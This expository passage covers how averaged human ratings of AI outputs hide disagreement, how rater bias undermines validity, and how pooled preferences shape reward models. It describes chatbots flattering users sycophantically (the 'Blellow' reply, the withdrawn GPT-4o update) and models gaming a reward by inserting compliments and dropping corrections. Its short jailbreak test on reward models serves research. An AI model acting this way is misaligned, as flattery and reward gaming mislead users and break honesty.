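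For a given mean $x$ on a five-point scale, the variance is largest when people choose only 1s and 5s. If a share $p$ choose 5, the mean is $1 + 4p$ and the variance is $16p(1-p)$. Writing $p$ in terms of $x$ turns this into

$$(x-1)(5-x) = -x^2 + 6x - 5 .$$

The SOS hypothesis, named after the standard deviation of opinion scores, says that the variance in a typical test is a fixed fraction $a$ of this maximum:

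$$\text{variance} = a\,(-x^2 + 6x - 5) .$$

$a$ is 0 when all raters give the same rating and 1 when they use only the two ends of the scale. Explanation A has a mean of 3.5, so its largest possible variance is 3.75. Its actual variance is 2.25, which gives $a = 2.25/3.75 = 0.6$. B has a variance of 0, so its $a$ is 0.

*Formal Definition of QoE Metrics* (2016) gives the calculation for ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so that scales of different lengths can be compared. ("QoE" stands for quality of experience.) For yes-or-no questions, $a$ is always 1. If 70% of people say yes, 30% must say no, so the mean shows the whole split.

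Analysts normally fit one $a$ to all the outputs in a test. Fitting it to A and B together by least squares gives $a = 0.28$, with predicted variances of about 1.05 for A and 1.12 for B. B then looks slightly more divisive than A, although everyone agreed about B. Testers need to report the spread for each output to show which ones divided people.

Pieper and Voran (2026), in *A Mixed-Behavior Vote Model for Multimedia Subjective Quality Votes, Means, and Variances*, fitted $a$ to 16 sets of speech, image and video ratings and found values from 0.145 to 0.255. The lowest value came from a set of telephone speech clips. For 28% of those clips, all 18 to 32 listeners gave the same score or used only two neighbouring scores, such as 3 and 4. The researchers also show that when $a$ is below 0.25, the formula predicts an impossibly small variance at some means, so it describes the general trend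 better than it describes individual outputs.

Pieper and Voran suggest that a fitted value above 0.54 means that ratings with several peaks play a significant part in a test. Explanation A has two peaks and an $a$ of 0.6, but ratings with one peak can produce the same value. If 40% of raters give an output a 5 and 15% give it each of the other four ratings, the only peak is at 5, yet the mean is still 3.5, the variance 2.25 and $a$ 0.6. That variance is above the 1.92 that they give as the limit for single-peaked ratings with that mean. Allowing for patterns like this one raises their threshold to about 0.61. A reader who knows only the mean and standard deviation can't tell this pattern from Explanation A's.

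People also disagree about what a large spread means. Pieper and Voran say that ratings with several peaks should be very rare in a careful experiment, and that seeing them consistently would point to bad design or poor rater behaviour. *Systematic Analysis of Experiment Precision Measures and Methods for Experiments Comparison* treats $a$ as a direct measure of an experiment's precision. This is reasonable for a noisy telephone line, where listeners hear the same fault and care about much the same things, but less so for mental-health advice, where a careful test might find two groups of psychiatrists who really disagree.

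### Why a confidence interval doesn't show disagreement

Readers sometimes take a narrow confidence interval as a sign that raters agreed. For one output with $n$ independent ratings and a standard deviation of $s$, the usual 95% interval is

$$\bar r \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} .$$

Like the standard error, it shrinks as raters are added, even if they disagree as much as before. The table shows this for explanation A when half of every panel gives it a 5 and half gives it a 2.

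| Raters | 95% interval for A's mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.57 to 4.43 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.21 to 3.79 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.41 to 3.59 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.47 to 3.53 | 1.5 |

Every rater in the largest panel is still 1.5 points from the mean. A reader who knows the number of raters, $n$, can recover the standard deviation by multiplying half the width of the 95% confidence interval by $\sqrt{n}/1.96$. Few readers will do this, so testers should print both the interval and the standard deviation.

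The calculation doesn't work for a whole system's score, because the interval around that score also reflects differences between the system's outputs. The standard deviation of all the ratings has the same problem. For example, the mental-health helpfulness scores from 2025 had a standard deviation near 1.0, which could mean that raters disagreed about each answer or that they agreed some answers were much better than others. To separate the two, testers can calculate the variance of each output's ratings and average those variances.

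### What each form of report shows

Testers can show more of the disagreement by reporting the share of raters who chose "poor" or worse and the share who chose "good" or better. They can also report quantiles, such as the 10th and 90th percentiles. The most complete summary for one output is the full distribution, which on a five-point scale is only five counts. The table shows each of these summaries for the original ten raters.

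| Report | Explanation A | Explanation B | What a reader learns about the raters | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.5 | 3.0 | Their average rating | Whether they agreed |
| Mean with 95% interval | 2.6 to 4.4 | 3.0 to 3.0 | How much the mean might change with similar raters | Their disagreement, unless the report gives their number |
| Standard deviation | 1.5 | 0 | How far a typical rating is from the mean | Whether they form camps |
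| Share at 2 or lower, share at 4 or higher | 50%, 50% | 0%, 0% | How many were dissatisfied and how many satisfied | How strongly they felt, and who they were |
| 10% and 90% quantiles | 2 and 5 | 3 and 3 | The range that covers most of them | How many hold each view within it |
| Full distribution | Five 2s, five 5s | Ten 3s | Every rating and how many people gave it | Who gave which rating |
| Group means | Novices 5, experts 2 | Both 3 | Which of the chosen groups differ | Disagreement within groups |
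| Individual ratings with anonymous rater numbers and backgrounds | All ten | All ten | Who disagrees, and whether the same people disagree about other outputs | Anything the testers didn't record |

The last row contains information that separate distributions can't. Suppose a third explanation also gets five 2s and five 5s. If the experts like it, a teacher could give A to novices and the third explanation to experts, and everyone would get an explanation they rated 5. If the novices like both, the experts need a different explanation. Each explanation's distribution is the same in both cases.

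No way of reporting ratings shows *why* raters disagree. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their approach before they start, so that each rating comes with a label such as "safety first". Such labels would have been stronger evidence than their interviews, which they held after the ratings and analysed to explain the patterns they had found.

### The case for publishing one number

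People often have to make one decision for everybody. A company may be able to release only one version of a chatbot, and a buyer comparing 30 systems can't study 30 distributions of ratings. If testers don't provide a single number, readers will produce their own, perhaps by looking only at the group that supports their favourite. Testers can at least choose a rule for combining the ratings before they see the results.

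But you can apply a decision rule without discarding the other figures, and the mean isn't always the right rule. A hospital might reject any response that a fifth of psychiatrists consider dangerous, however high its average rating, and it would need the distribution of ratings to do that. Some decisions also don't need one answer for everybody, as with the teacher who has two kinds of pupil.

A second argument is that means for small groups are unreliable. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports between 1,392 and 14,266 votes per ethnic group in the chatbot comparisons by Petrova and colleagues. Random errors would be about three times as large for the smallest group as for the largest. Combining characteristics makes the problem worse. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) analyses ratings from two genders, five ethnic groups and three age groups,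 which make 30 combinations. Ten raters from each would mean 300 people per output.

Testers can reduce the noise with partial pooling, which Petrova and colleagues use in their model. In its simplest form, it moves each group's mean towards the overall mean, and moves small groups further:

$$\hat m_g = \bar m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n_g}\,(m_g - \bar m) .$$

Here $m_g$ is the group's own mean, $n_g$ is its number of raters, $\bar m$ is the overall mean, $\tau^2$ is the variance between groups and $\sigma^2$ is the variance within them. Suppose $\bar m$ is 3.5, $m_g$ is 2.0, $\tau^2$ is 0.25 and $\sigma^2$ is 1. The group's estimate is then 2.25 if it has 20 raters and 3.0 if it has two. This adjustment protects readers from chance results in small groups, but it also makes a small group with truly unusual opinions look more like everyone else, so testers should publish the group's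 size and an interval too.

The third argument is that somebody has to choose the groups, and the choice is open to dispute. Ali and colleagues found that gender affected toxicity ratings but age didn't. In a set of 107,620 comments described in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, religious leaning, age and sexuality had the most significant effects on toxicity ratings. Grouping raters by nationality is also open to dispute. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) cites one study in which the effects of demographic characteristics on people's values varied between countries, and another in which culture made little or no difference to the effects of age and gender.

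Comparing groups of raters can be more informative when the comparison accounts for other differences between them. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of harm ratings for AI-generated images, divides the ratings by topic and by the raters' other characteristics before comparing men with women, so that a difference due to ethnicity is less likely to be mistaken for one due to gender. This doesn't settle which groups should have a separate figure.

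The full distribution avoids that dispute because it doesn't use groups. If testers also release the individual ratings, other people can try their own groupings, but this can threaten raters' privacy. In *CodecMOS-Accent*, a "Scottish mean" would have been the mean of one person's ratings. In such cases, testers can publish the distribution for all raters and give backgrounds only in broader categories.

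## Whether an averaged rating measures quality

Publishing every rating would show how ten people responded to explanation A, but not whether A is good. If the experts are right that it contains a mistake, half the panel gave top marks to a false explanation. Anyone who treats an averaged score as a measure of quality needs evidence that raters respond to quality itself rather than to something that tends to go with it.

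### How to argue that a score is valid

Psychologists who design tests first define the construct, which is what the test is meant to measure. They then check whether the score covers all of the construct, agrees with other measures of it, doesn't agree too closely with measures of different things, and predicts what it should. A score can pass one check and fail another. For example, if someone used a bathroom scale to measure height, its readings would agree somewhat with a tape measure's but far more with another bathroom scale's.

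"Helpfulness" is easier to define than "quality" because help implies a person and a purpose, such as a pupil trying to understand fractions. "Quality" implies neither, so the testers have to specify both. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told raters to score chatbot answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, and to consider how happy they would be to receive each answer. The mean of these scores is a reasonable measure of expected satisfaction, but calling it a measure of quality requires separate evidence.

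Nobody can check whether a rating covers every part of quality until the testers list those parts. For example, a medical answer is helpful only if it is correct, the patient can understand it, and acting on it is safe. A rater who is asked only how helpful the answer is will judge whichever of these they happen to think of.

Agreement with another measure is stronger evidence that a rating measures what it is meant to when the two measures work differently. Two panels of similar people can make the same mistakes, but a panel's ratings and the time people take to finish a task are probably not wrong in the same way. A tester can check ratings of helpfulness against those times, but the only available check on a rating of undefined "quality" is usually another rating.

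Testers can compare correlations to check whether a score measures the intended property or a different one. Suppose a panel's accuracy scores correlate at 0.3 with a specialist's fact-check of the same answers, and at 0.8 with the panel's own clarity scores. The "accuracy" scores are then closer to a measure of clarity. Length, fluency, a confident tone and the system's reputation are the properties most likely to distort ratings of helpfulness and quality.

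Finally, a valid score should predict an outcome. If A helps novices more than B does, novices who read A should know more afterwards. A tester could give A to a random half of a group of novices and B to the rest, then test them a week later. The novices in the running example gave A a 5 and B a 3. If B's readers did better on the test, the ratings would have ranked A and B in the wrong order. It is less clear what high "quality" should predict, since learning, sales and repeat visits each correspond to a different definition.

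### Errors that raters don't notice

Hosking and colleagues tested coverage with 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Most came from 2023 language models, which are now very old. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error, while another gave it an overall score. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how many points each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

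This could mean that raters don't mind factual errors or that they don't notice them. A second experiment supports the idea that they don't notice them. Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write in a particular style, such as cautious or assertive, and collected 1,500 answers. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

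| Style of answer | Crowdworkers reported a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive style, where the researchers found the most. However, the sample of 300 answers included only 60 in each of the five styles, and fewer after excluding refusals. The researchers' figures imply roughly 6 errors in the cautious answers and 14 in the assertive ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, and they describe their checks as not strictly unbiased. But the gap between the crowdworkers' 2.2% and the researchers' 24.6% for assertive answers is much too large for chance to explain, so the crowdworkers almost certainly missed most of the errors in those answers.

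The annotators had instructions to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, but the pay left little time for this. They earned £0.60 for checking two answers for seven kinds of error. At the median rate of just over £13 an hour, that is less than three minutes for both answers.

Measuring agreement between raters, the usual check, wouldn't have revealed the problem. In the first experiment, agreement about factual errors was 0.64 on a measure where 1 is perfect, which the researchers call good. The problem is also hard to see in the average. If one rater in five notices a false statement and takes off two points for it, the average falls by only 0.4, however large the panel.

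The percentages are out of date because newer models make different mistakes. But a rater who lacks the ability or time to check a claim will have the same difficulty with any model. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained raters with an incentive to be careful, which should help with errors that a careful person can find.

### Ratings and expectations

Raters can also respond to what they have heard about a system. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 American crowdworkers each use one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Participants first saw a page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page was accurate for a third of them. Another third, the "oversold" group, read about a stronger model than the one they used, so someone using GPT-3.5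 might think it was GPT-5. The "undersold" group read about a weaker one.

Everyone then worked with the model on three tasks: recreating a picture, writing a message to an employer and inventing funny phrases from sets of initials. They rated the model before and after the session. The table shows their average ratings after reading a description but before using the model.

| Description | Useful and easy to use (1–5) | Intelligent (1–7) |
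|---|---|---|
| Oversold | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Accurate | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Undersold | 3.96 | 4.79 |

The oversold group started ahead of the undersold group by 0.43 standard deviations on the first scale and 0.66 on the second. The gap narrowed after the session but didn't close. The paper's main text gives no significance test for the remaining gap, so its size is uncertain. Still, two-thirds of the oversold participants used a bottom-tier model and none used a top-tier one, while two-thirds of the undersold participants used a top-tier model and none used a bottom-tier one. Ratings that followed the models' real ability should therefore have put the undersold group ahead by the end.

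The study also has evidence that using an AI system corrects people's expectations of it. The less accurate a description was, the more ratings moved in the right direction after the session.

Morabito and colleagues then looked for what predicted each person's change of opinion. The figures below are standardised, so a value of 0.5 means that people one standard deviation higher on the predictor changed their rating by half a standard deviation more.

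| Predictor | Change in usefulness rating | Change in intelligence rating |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Gain in confidence at working with the model | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |

The last row is less impressive than it looks, because people who say a model exceeded their expectations will naturally rate it higher than they did beforehand. The researchers reply that participants answered the two sets of questions at different times and on different scales, but the questions still overlap in meaning.

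The first row has a different weakness, which is that GPT-5 scored the finished work. Its scores had a correlation of only about 0.30 with human scores, about the same as between human scorers. Random error in a predictor pulls its estimated effect towards zero. Even without that problem, the sample of 162 gives the 0.11 estimate a 95% interval of about −0.05 to 0.27. GPT-5's scores did reflect some real differences, since stronger models led to significantly higher scores, while the description people had read made no significant difference.

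The experiment is good evidence that a description can change ratings without changing the work. The subtitle says that evaluations reflect expectations *more than* performance, which is harder to establish with such a noisy measure of performance. Morabito and colleagues also apply their conclusion to public leaderboards, but visitors there usually compare anonymous answers, whereas the participants believed they knew which model they were using. The paper leaves open how much anonymity would help. The results apply more directly to satisfaction surveys and to ratings inside a named product. Testers can hide the name there too, or ask people what they expect before they start and take the answers into account.

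### Judging one property by another

Even when a rating form has separate questions, raters may give much the same answer to all of them. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, studied sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of honesty. In one prompt, an imaginary user who had invented a colour called "Blellow" wanted to hear that it was a breakthrough. A model called him a visionary and compared him with Leonardo da Vinci.

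The reply is extremely flattering, but the request was harmless, so the model had no reason to refuse it. Sycophancy and refusal are therefore different properties. Five people rated 73 such replies on both, producing 236 sets of ratings. After Keough reversed the refusal scores so that both scales ran the same way, the correlation between them was 0.71. The raters treated flattering the user and failing to refuse as nearly the same fault. When a language model scored the same replies, the correlation was only 0.07.

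Keough warns readers not to rely on this panel. He was one of the five raters, and three others were members of his family. The raters weren't blind to his hypotheses, and they agreed poorly on how sycophantic a reply was (average kappa 0.21). He treats their ratings as a consistency check on the language model and leaves open whether untrained people *should* separate the two properties.

The contrast between 0.71 and 0.07 is also larger than it would be in a typical sample, because Keough chose replies on which the language model's repeated votes had disagreed. Over all 8,830 replies in the study, the model's correlation was 0.36, and three other language models had correlations between 0.23 and 0.41 on a sample of 1,200. The people still seem to have merged the properties more than any of the models did, but nobody knows what correlation a perfect rater would have found.

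In the same data, the language model and the panel agreed well when Keough reduced each reply to a yes-or-no verdict, with a kappa of 0.78, but their five-point scores for how sycophantic each reply was had a correlation of only 0.23. A tester who checked only the verdicts might wrongly trust the scores as well.

Hosking and colleagues have cleaner evidence of merging, because they knew the right answer. They sometimes showed raters a reply a model had written for a different request. Raters correctly marked these replies as irrelevant, but they also marked them as more likely to contain factual errors and to contradict themselves. Neither fault depends on the request, and the researchers had told raters to judge facts regardless of it. This is a halo effect, in which a general impression affects judgements of particular properties. Averaging removes some of the effect if different raters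 form different impressions, but the effect stays in the mean if an irrelevant reply puts everyone off.

### Felt help and measured help

The most direct check on helpfulness is to compare how much people think a system helped with how much it did. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, says its own study is the only one on AI and productivity to have measured both for the same people in a real working environment. In that study, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 16 programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI tools on each task.

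The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected the tools to reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards they thought the reduction had been 20%.

The programmers also reported their own working times after each task, but they needed only a clock to do so. To estimate how much time a tool saved, they would have had to compare each task with the same task done the other way, and no one did any task twice. The estimates may therefore have relied on what people already believed. After doing the tasks, the programmers lowered their estimate only from 24% to 20%, and outside experts in economics and machine learning had forecast even larger savings of 39% and 38%.

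Becker and colleagues caution that the slowdown may apply only to experienced people working on large, mature projects with the tools of early 2025. METR started a new trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and over 800 tasks. Ten people from the original study took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new participants took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference.

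In its February report on this trial, METR (2026) considers the figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% held back tasks for the same reason. The pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour. METR thinks AI tools now probably speed programmers up more than they did in early 2025. The report doesn't compare the new times with the participants' own average estimate, so it doesn't show whether the gap between the perceived and measured effects of AI has changed.

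A survey can at least show how much the definition of "help" matters. For a May report, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about both speed and value. The median worker reported being three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Speed and value can differ because someone might use AI to build an elaborate chart in a tenth of the usual time and still gain little if the chart wasn't important. Two of the questions about value also produced different answers when they should have produced equivalent ones.

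METR also doubts the size of these gains. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group, though they may have overcorrected. Seven people reported gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them, and it concluded that both had exaggerated. METR also points out that checking one self-report against another does little to show whether either is accurate.

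Saving time is only one kind of benefit. Some programmers in the second trial said that their finished work differed with and without AI, such as in how many tests they wrote, and slower work can produce a better result. But programmers in the first trial were asked specifically about time, and their average answer had the wrong sign. Averaging people's ratings of how much AI helped them can therefore give the wrong direction for an effect as well as the wrong size, even when the raters are experts judging their own work.

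### Whether quality has one dimension

Even if raters could judge each property perfectly, they would still have to combine those judgments into one rating. Suppose there are two answers, V and W, to a question about a medicine, and all raters agree on how each answer scores on each property.

| | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| V | 5 | 2 |
| W | 4 | 4 |

If accuracy has weight $w$ and clarity has weight $1 - w$, the overall scores are

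$$V = 5w + 2(1-w) = 2 + 3w, \qquad W = 4w + 4(1-w) = 4 .$$

V is better if accuracy has more than two-thirds of the weight, and W is better if it has less. The right weight depends on what the answer is for, not on the accuracy and clarity scores, and a pharmacist and a worried patient could reasonably choose different weights. The order is the same under any weights only when one answer is at least as good as the other on every property.

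With a single overall rating, the ranking depends on how much weight each rater privately gives to each quality. Suppose six students give accuracy a weight of 0.5, four nurses give it 0.9, and all of them can use decimals. The students rate V at 3.5 and the nurses rate it at 4.7, for an average of 3.98, so W wins with 4.00. If a nurse replaces one student, V wins with 4.10. All the raters agree on how accurate and how clear the answers are, so the winner changes only because their priorities differ. Averaging the ratings amounts to giving accuracy a weight of 0.66 with the first panel and 0.70 with the second, though none of the raters or testers chose those weights.

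Knowing the average weight isn't enough to reconstruct the overall score. Let $a$ and $c$ be a rater's scores for the accuracy and clarity of one output, and let $w$ be that rater's weight for accuracy. With bars for averages over the panel, the mean overall rating is

$$\bar c + \bar w\,(\bar a - \bar c) + \operatorname{Cov}(w,\, a - c) .$$

The last term, a covariance, matters when the people who see a fault are also the ones who care about it. Everyone gave Explanation A a 5 for ease of understanding, but novices gave it a 5 for accuracy and experts gave it a 2. Suppose novices give accuracy a weight of 0.2 and experts give it a weight of 1. Combining the average accuracy score of 3.5 with the average weight of 0.6 would give an overall score of 4.1. The actual average of the overall ratings is 3.5, because the experts, who spotted the mistake, also gave accuracy more weight.

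The rating form can change how much weight raters give to different qualities. Hosking and colleagues also collected overall scores from the crowdworkers who had just checked the texts for errors. Those scores depended more on the errors than did the scores from people who hadn't seen the list of errors to check for.

Some researchers use factor analysis to count the dimensions in a set of ratings. They collect ratings of many outputs on several properties, calculate the correlation between each pair of properties, and look for a few underlying variables, called factors, that could explain the correlations. If one factor is enough, each property $p$ has a loading $\lambda_p$, and the correlation between properties $p$ and $q$ is $\lambda_p \lambda_q$. For example, loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would produce correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. If the observed correlations fit this pattern,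 the separate ratings mostly rise and fall together and one number preserves most of their information; otherwise, a single score hides differences that raters can detect.

A single factor can come from the raters instead of the outputs. A halo effect makes all the ratings rise and fall together even if the properties are unrelated. Testers can reduce this by having different people rate each property, or by fact-checking the outputs to measure accuracy.

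The choice of outputs can also create a factor. Of answers V and W, one is more accurate and the other is clearer. Adding three gibberish answers, each scoring 1 on both properties, produces a correlation of 0.73 between accuracy and clarity across the five answers. Including a few broken systems in a study may therefore make accuracy and clarity look like one general "quality", even when they compete among good systems.

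Factor analysis can't choose the weights either, because it describes how often properties vary together, not how much each one matters. This is clearest with rare faults. In the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues, harmful content appeared in less than 1% of the texts, and the regression gave it no weight, though the researchers didn't conclude that harm is unimportant. A dangerous instruction in one medical answer out of 500 would barely affect any correlation, but a hospital might still reject the system because of it.

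### When the average reaction is the property

All these failures can happen only if an output has some property that raters can get wrong. The strongest defence of averaged ratings is that some properties consist of people's reactions. A voice is pleasant if its listeners find it pleasant, and a joke that amuses nobody isn't funny. For such a property, the average reaction of the right people is what we want to measure, and asking a larger sample of them is the proper way to measure it.

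The defence suits the method's original use. A telephone company that wanted satisfied customers needed to know whether a representative group of callers found a line acceptable, but not whether they were right to. Much testing of synthetic voices has a similar purpose.

The defence applies to a quality only if people in the right group, judging under good conditions, could not all be mistaken about it. If all the intended listeners enjoy a voice, it is pleasant to them. But a dose may be dangerous even if every patient and doctor on a panel believes it is safe. The defence therefore doesn't cover safety, accuracy or time saved. It covers naturalness if that means sounding like a real person, because listeners' reactions decide that, but not if it means that the recording really came from one.

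Even for pleasantness, testers have to specify whose reactions count and under what conditions. Expectations make the conditions hard to choose. If people enjoy a voice more because a page described it as the latest model, the extra enjoyment is real, but it is a reaction to the voice and the description together. A company that will sell the voice with that description may want to include the effect, but an engineer choosing between two voices should hide their names from listeners. A rating is also only a report of a reaction, and a listener who wants to be polite may report it inaccurately.

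The defence applies to only part of helpfulness. One programmer from METR's original trial hesitated to join the second because it meant giving up AI tools for some tasks, saying, "I really like using AI!" Programmers are the best authorities on whether they enjoy their tools, and averaging their answers would validly measure that. But to find out whether the tools save time, METR had to compare working times.

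The same distinction applies to the reply about Blellow. A real user who asked for that praise might be delighted with it, and the average rating from many such users would correctly measure how pleasing the reply was, but it would not be evidence that he had invented a colour.

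## What happens when averages train or judge AI systems

If a developer trained a chatbot to earn high ratings from such users, it would produce more replies like the one about Blellow. Developers do train chatbots on pooled human judgements, and they also treat those judgements as the correct answers when checking LLM judges, the language models that rate outputs in place of people. In both cases, other systems then depend on a summary of some people's opinions, usually without any record of whose they were.

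### From raters to a reward model

Training typically starts with raters choosing the better of two answers to the same request. The developer pools everyone's choices into one dataset, where each entry contains the request, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. The developer then trains a reward model on these entries to score any answer, and adjusts the chatbot until its answers score highly. Developers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback.

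Pooling removes the raters' identities from the data. The company may keep a record of who made each choice, but the reward model doesn't receive it.

Most reward models use the same kind of formula as chatbot leaderboards, which predicts the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another using only the difference between the two answers' scores. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. Each answer gets one score for all raters, even if half of them loved it and half thought it was useless.

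### Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater received. They proved that ordinary preference learning deals with hidden context by ranking answers by their Borda count, a voting rule.

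An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to one of the other answers. With $m$ answers,

$$B(a) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{b \neq a} P(\text{a random rater prefers } a \text{ to } b) ,$$

where a tie counts as half. (The paper divides by $m$ and includes a tie between $a$ and itself, which leaves the order unchanged.) The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of answers appears equally often. Real datasets often have only two answers to each request, so a reward model has to generalise from similar requests and may not follow the Borda count exactly.

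Suppose the ratings correctly measure how much each explanation is worth to each person in the population with 40% novices and 60% experts. A third explanation, C, is worth 4 to a novice and 1 to an expert.

| Explanation | Novices (40%) | Experts (60%) | Average | Borda count, A and B only | Borda count, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
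| C | 4 | 1 | 2.2 | – | 0.2 |

With only A and B in the dataset, the Borda count is a majority vote, so the reward model ranks B first even though A has the higher average. Adding C puts A first, because everyone prefers A to C while the novices prefer C to B. Nobody's preference between A and B has changed. The order of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the developer happened to collect.

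Raters can also have a reason to lie. If all the experts claimed to prefer C to A, A's count would fall to 0.4 and their favourite, B, would win again. A rater who sees one pair at a time would find this hard to plan.

The Borda count reflects how strongly people prefer one answer to another only through the number of other answers they would rank between the two. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose one point from seeing the information, because it wastes their time, and the other 20% gain 20 points. The information is worth 3.2 points on average, but it wins only a fifth of the comparisons, so the reward model gives it a low score.

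Ignoring the strength of preferences also has advantages. It gives no extra influence to someone who uses only 1s and 5s, and the paper warns that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average value if opinions vary around each answer's average independently and in the same way for every answer. A and B break this condition because people disagree about A and agree about B. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from choices alone, which don't show how strong each preference is.

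All of this applies to pooled choices even when no one uses them to train a chatbot. A leaderboard that fits the same formula to visitors' choices also ranks systems by Borda count, under the same conditions. On a leaderboard, advice about the Pell Grant would only get a low score, but a chatbot trained on that score might stop giving the advice, even to students who need it.

### Learning a distribution of scores

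Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each answer a distribution of possible scores. In one version, the distribution is a bell curve. If the curves for answers $a$ and $b$ have means $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ and standard deviations $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_b$, the predicted probability that a rater prefers $a$ is

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \Phi(d/s), \qquad \text{where } d = \mu_a - \mu_b \text{ and } s^2 = \sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 .$$

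A wide bell curve is a sign that the answer's value depends on information missing from the model's input. The other version replaces the curve with a set of evenly spaced scores and learns a probability for each.

The researchers tested both versions on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Raters had compared half the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness, but the reward model's training data didn't show which instruction applied to which pair. In the bell-curve version, differences between the answers' mean scores made up 89% of the total variance when the model was trained on the helpfulness half alone, and 77% when it was trained on the harmlessness half alone. The figure fell to 53% when the model was trained on both halves together, so the method had detected that information was missing.

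They then tried jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each prompt had one safe answer and one harmful one, and they counted how often the reward model scored the harmful one higher. The "cautious" rows use the 1st percentile of each answer's score distribution instead of the mean.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Matches raters on helpfulness |
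|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Evenly spaced scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Evenly spaced scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both versions that learned a distribution did worse than the ordinary model until the researchers also used the cautious score, which penalises answers that look good by one standard and bad by the other. The experiment tested only the reward models, so it doesn't show how a chatbot trained with them would behave.

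The hidden context in this test was the instruction rather than the person. Like a standard deviation, a wide distribution can show that people disagree about an answer but not who dislikes it. The formula also treats the two scores in a comparison as independent, although the same rater judges both answers.

Developers who have recorded the missing information can use it, for example by training separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness and deciding openly how to combine them. They can also keep disagreeing ratings in the training data. In 2025, Ali and colleagues trained language models on the toxicity ratings in which they had found differences between groups. Keeping the disagreement reduced toxicity by roughly 53% more than replacing it with a majority vote. This suggests that the minority ratings contained useful information, but a less toxic model doesn't necessarily represent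 each group's views better.

### Why training can magnify a small error

Suppose an answer's score is its real quality plus an error, and that quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The score then has a respectable correlation of 0.71 with quality. For an answer picked at random, the expected error is zero. But if a developer generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be about 1.8 points too high on average, because answers with large positive errors are more likely to score highest. With 1,000 answers, the excess is about 2.3 points.

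The winner in this example is still much better than a typical answer, because quality helped it win as much as the error did. The outcome is worse when a chatbot can increase the error more easily than the quality. Suppose raters add half a point to any answer that compliments them. If compliments are rare, they hardly affect a comparison between systems. But a chatbot trained on the score can put a compliment in every answer, and it may also leave out a correction that the user wouldn't like.

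Adding more raters doesn't correct errors they all share, such as adding half a point too many or missing the same flaws. An average can therefore be a fair measure of the answers people have already rated but a poor target for producing new ones.

Some of the error may come from the reward model rather than the raters. The model must estimate scores for answers unlike any in its training data, and training the chatbot also favours answers whose estimates are too high.

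### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and soon withdrew the update because users complained that the model had become sycophantic. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

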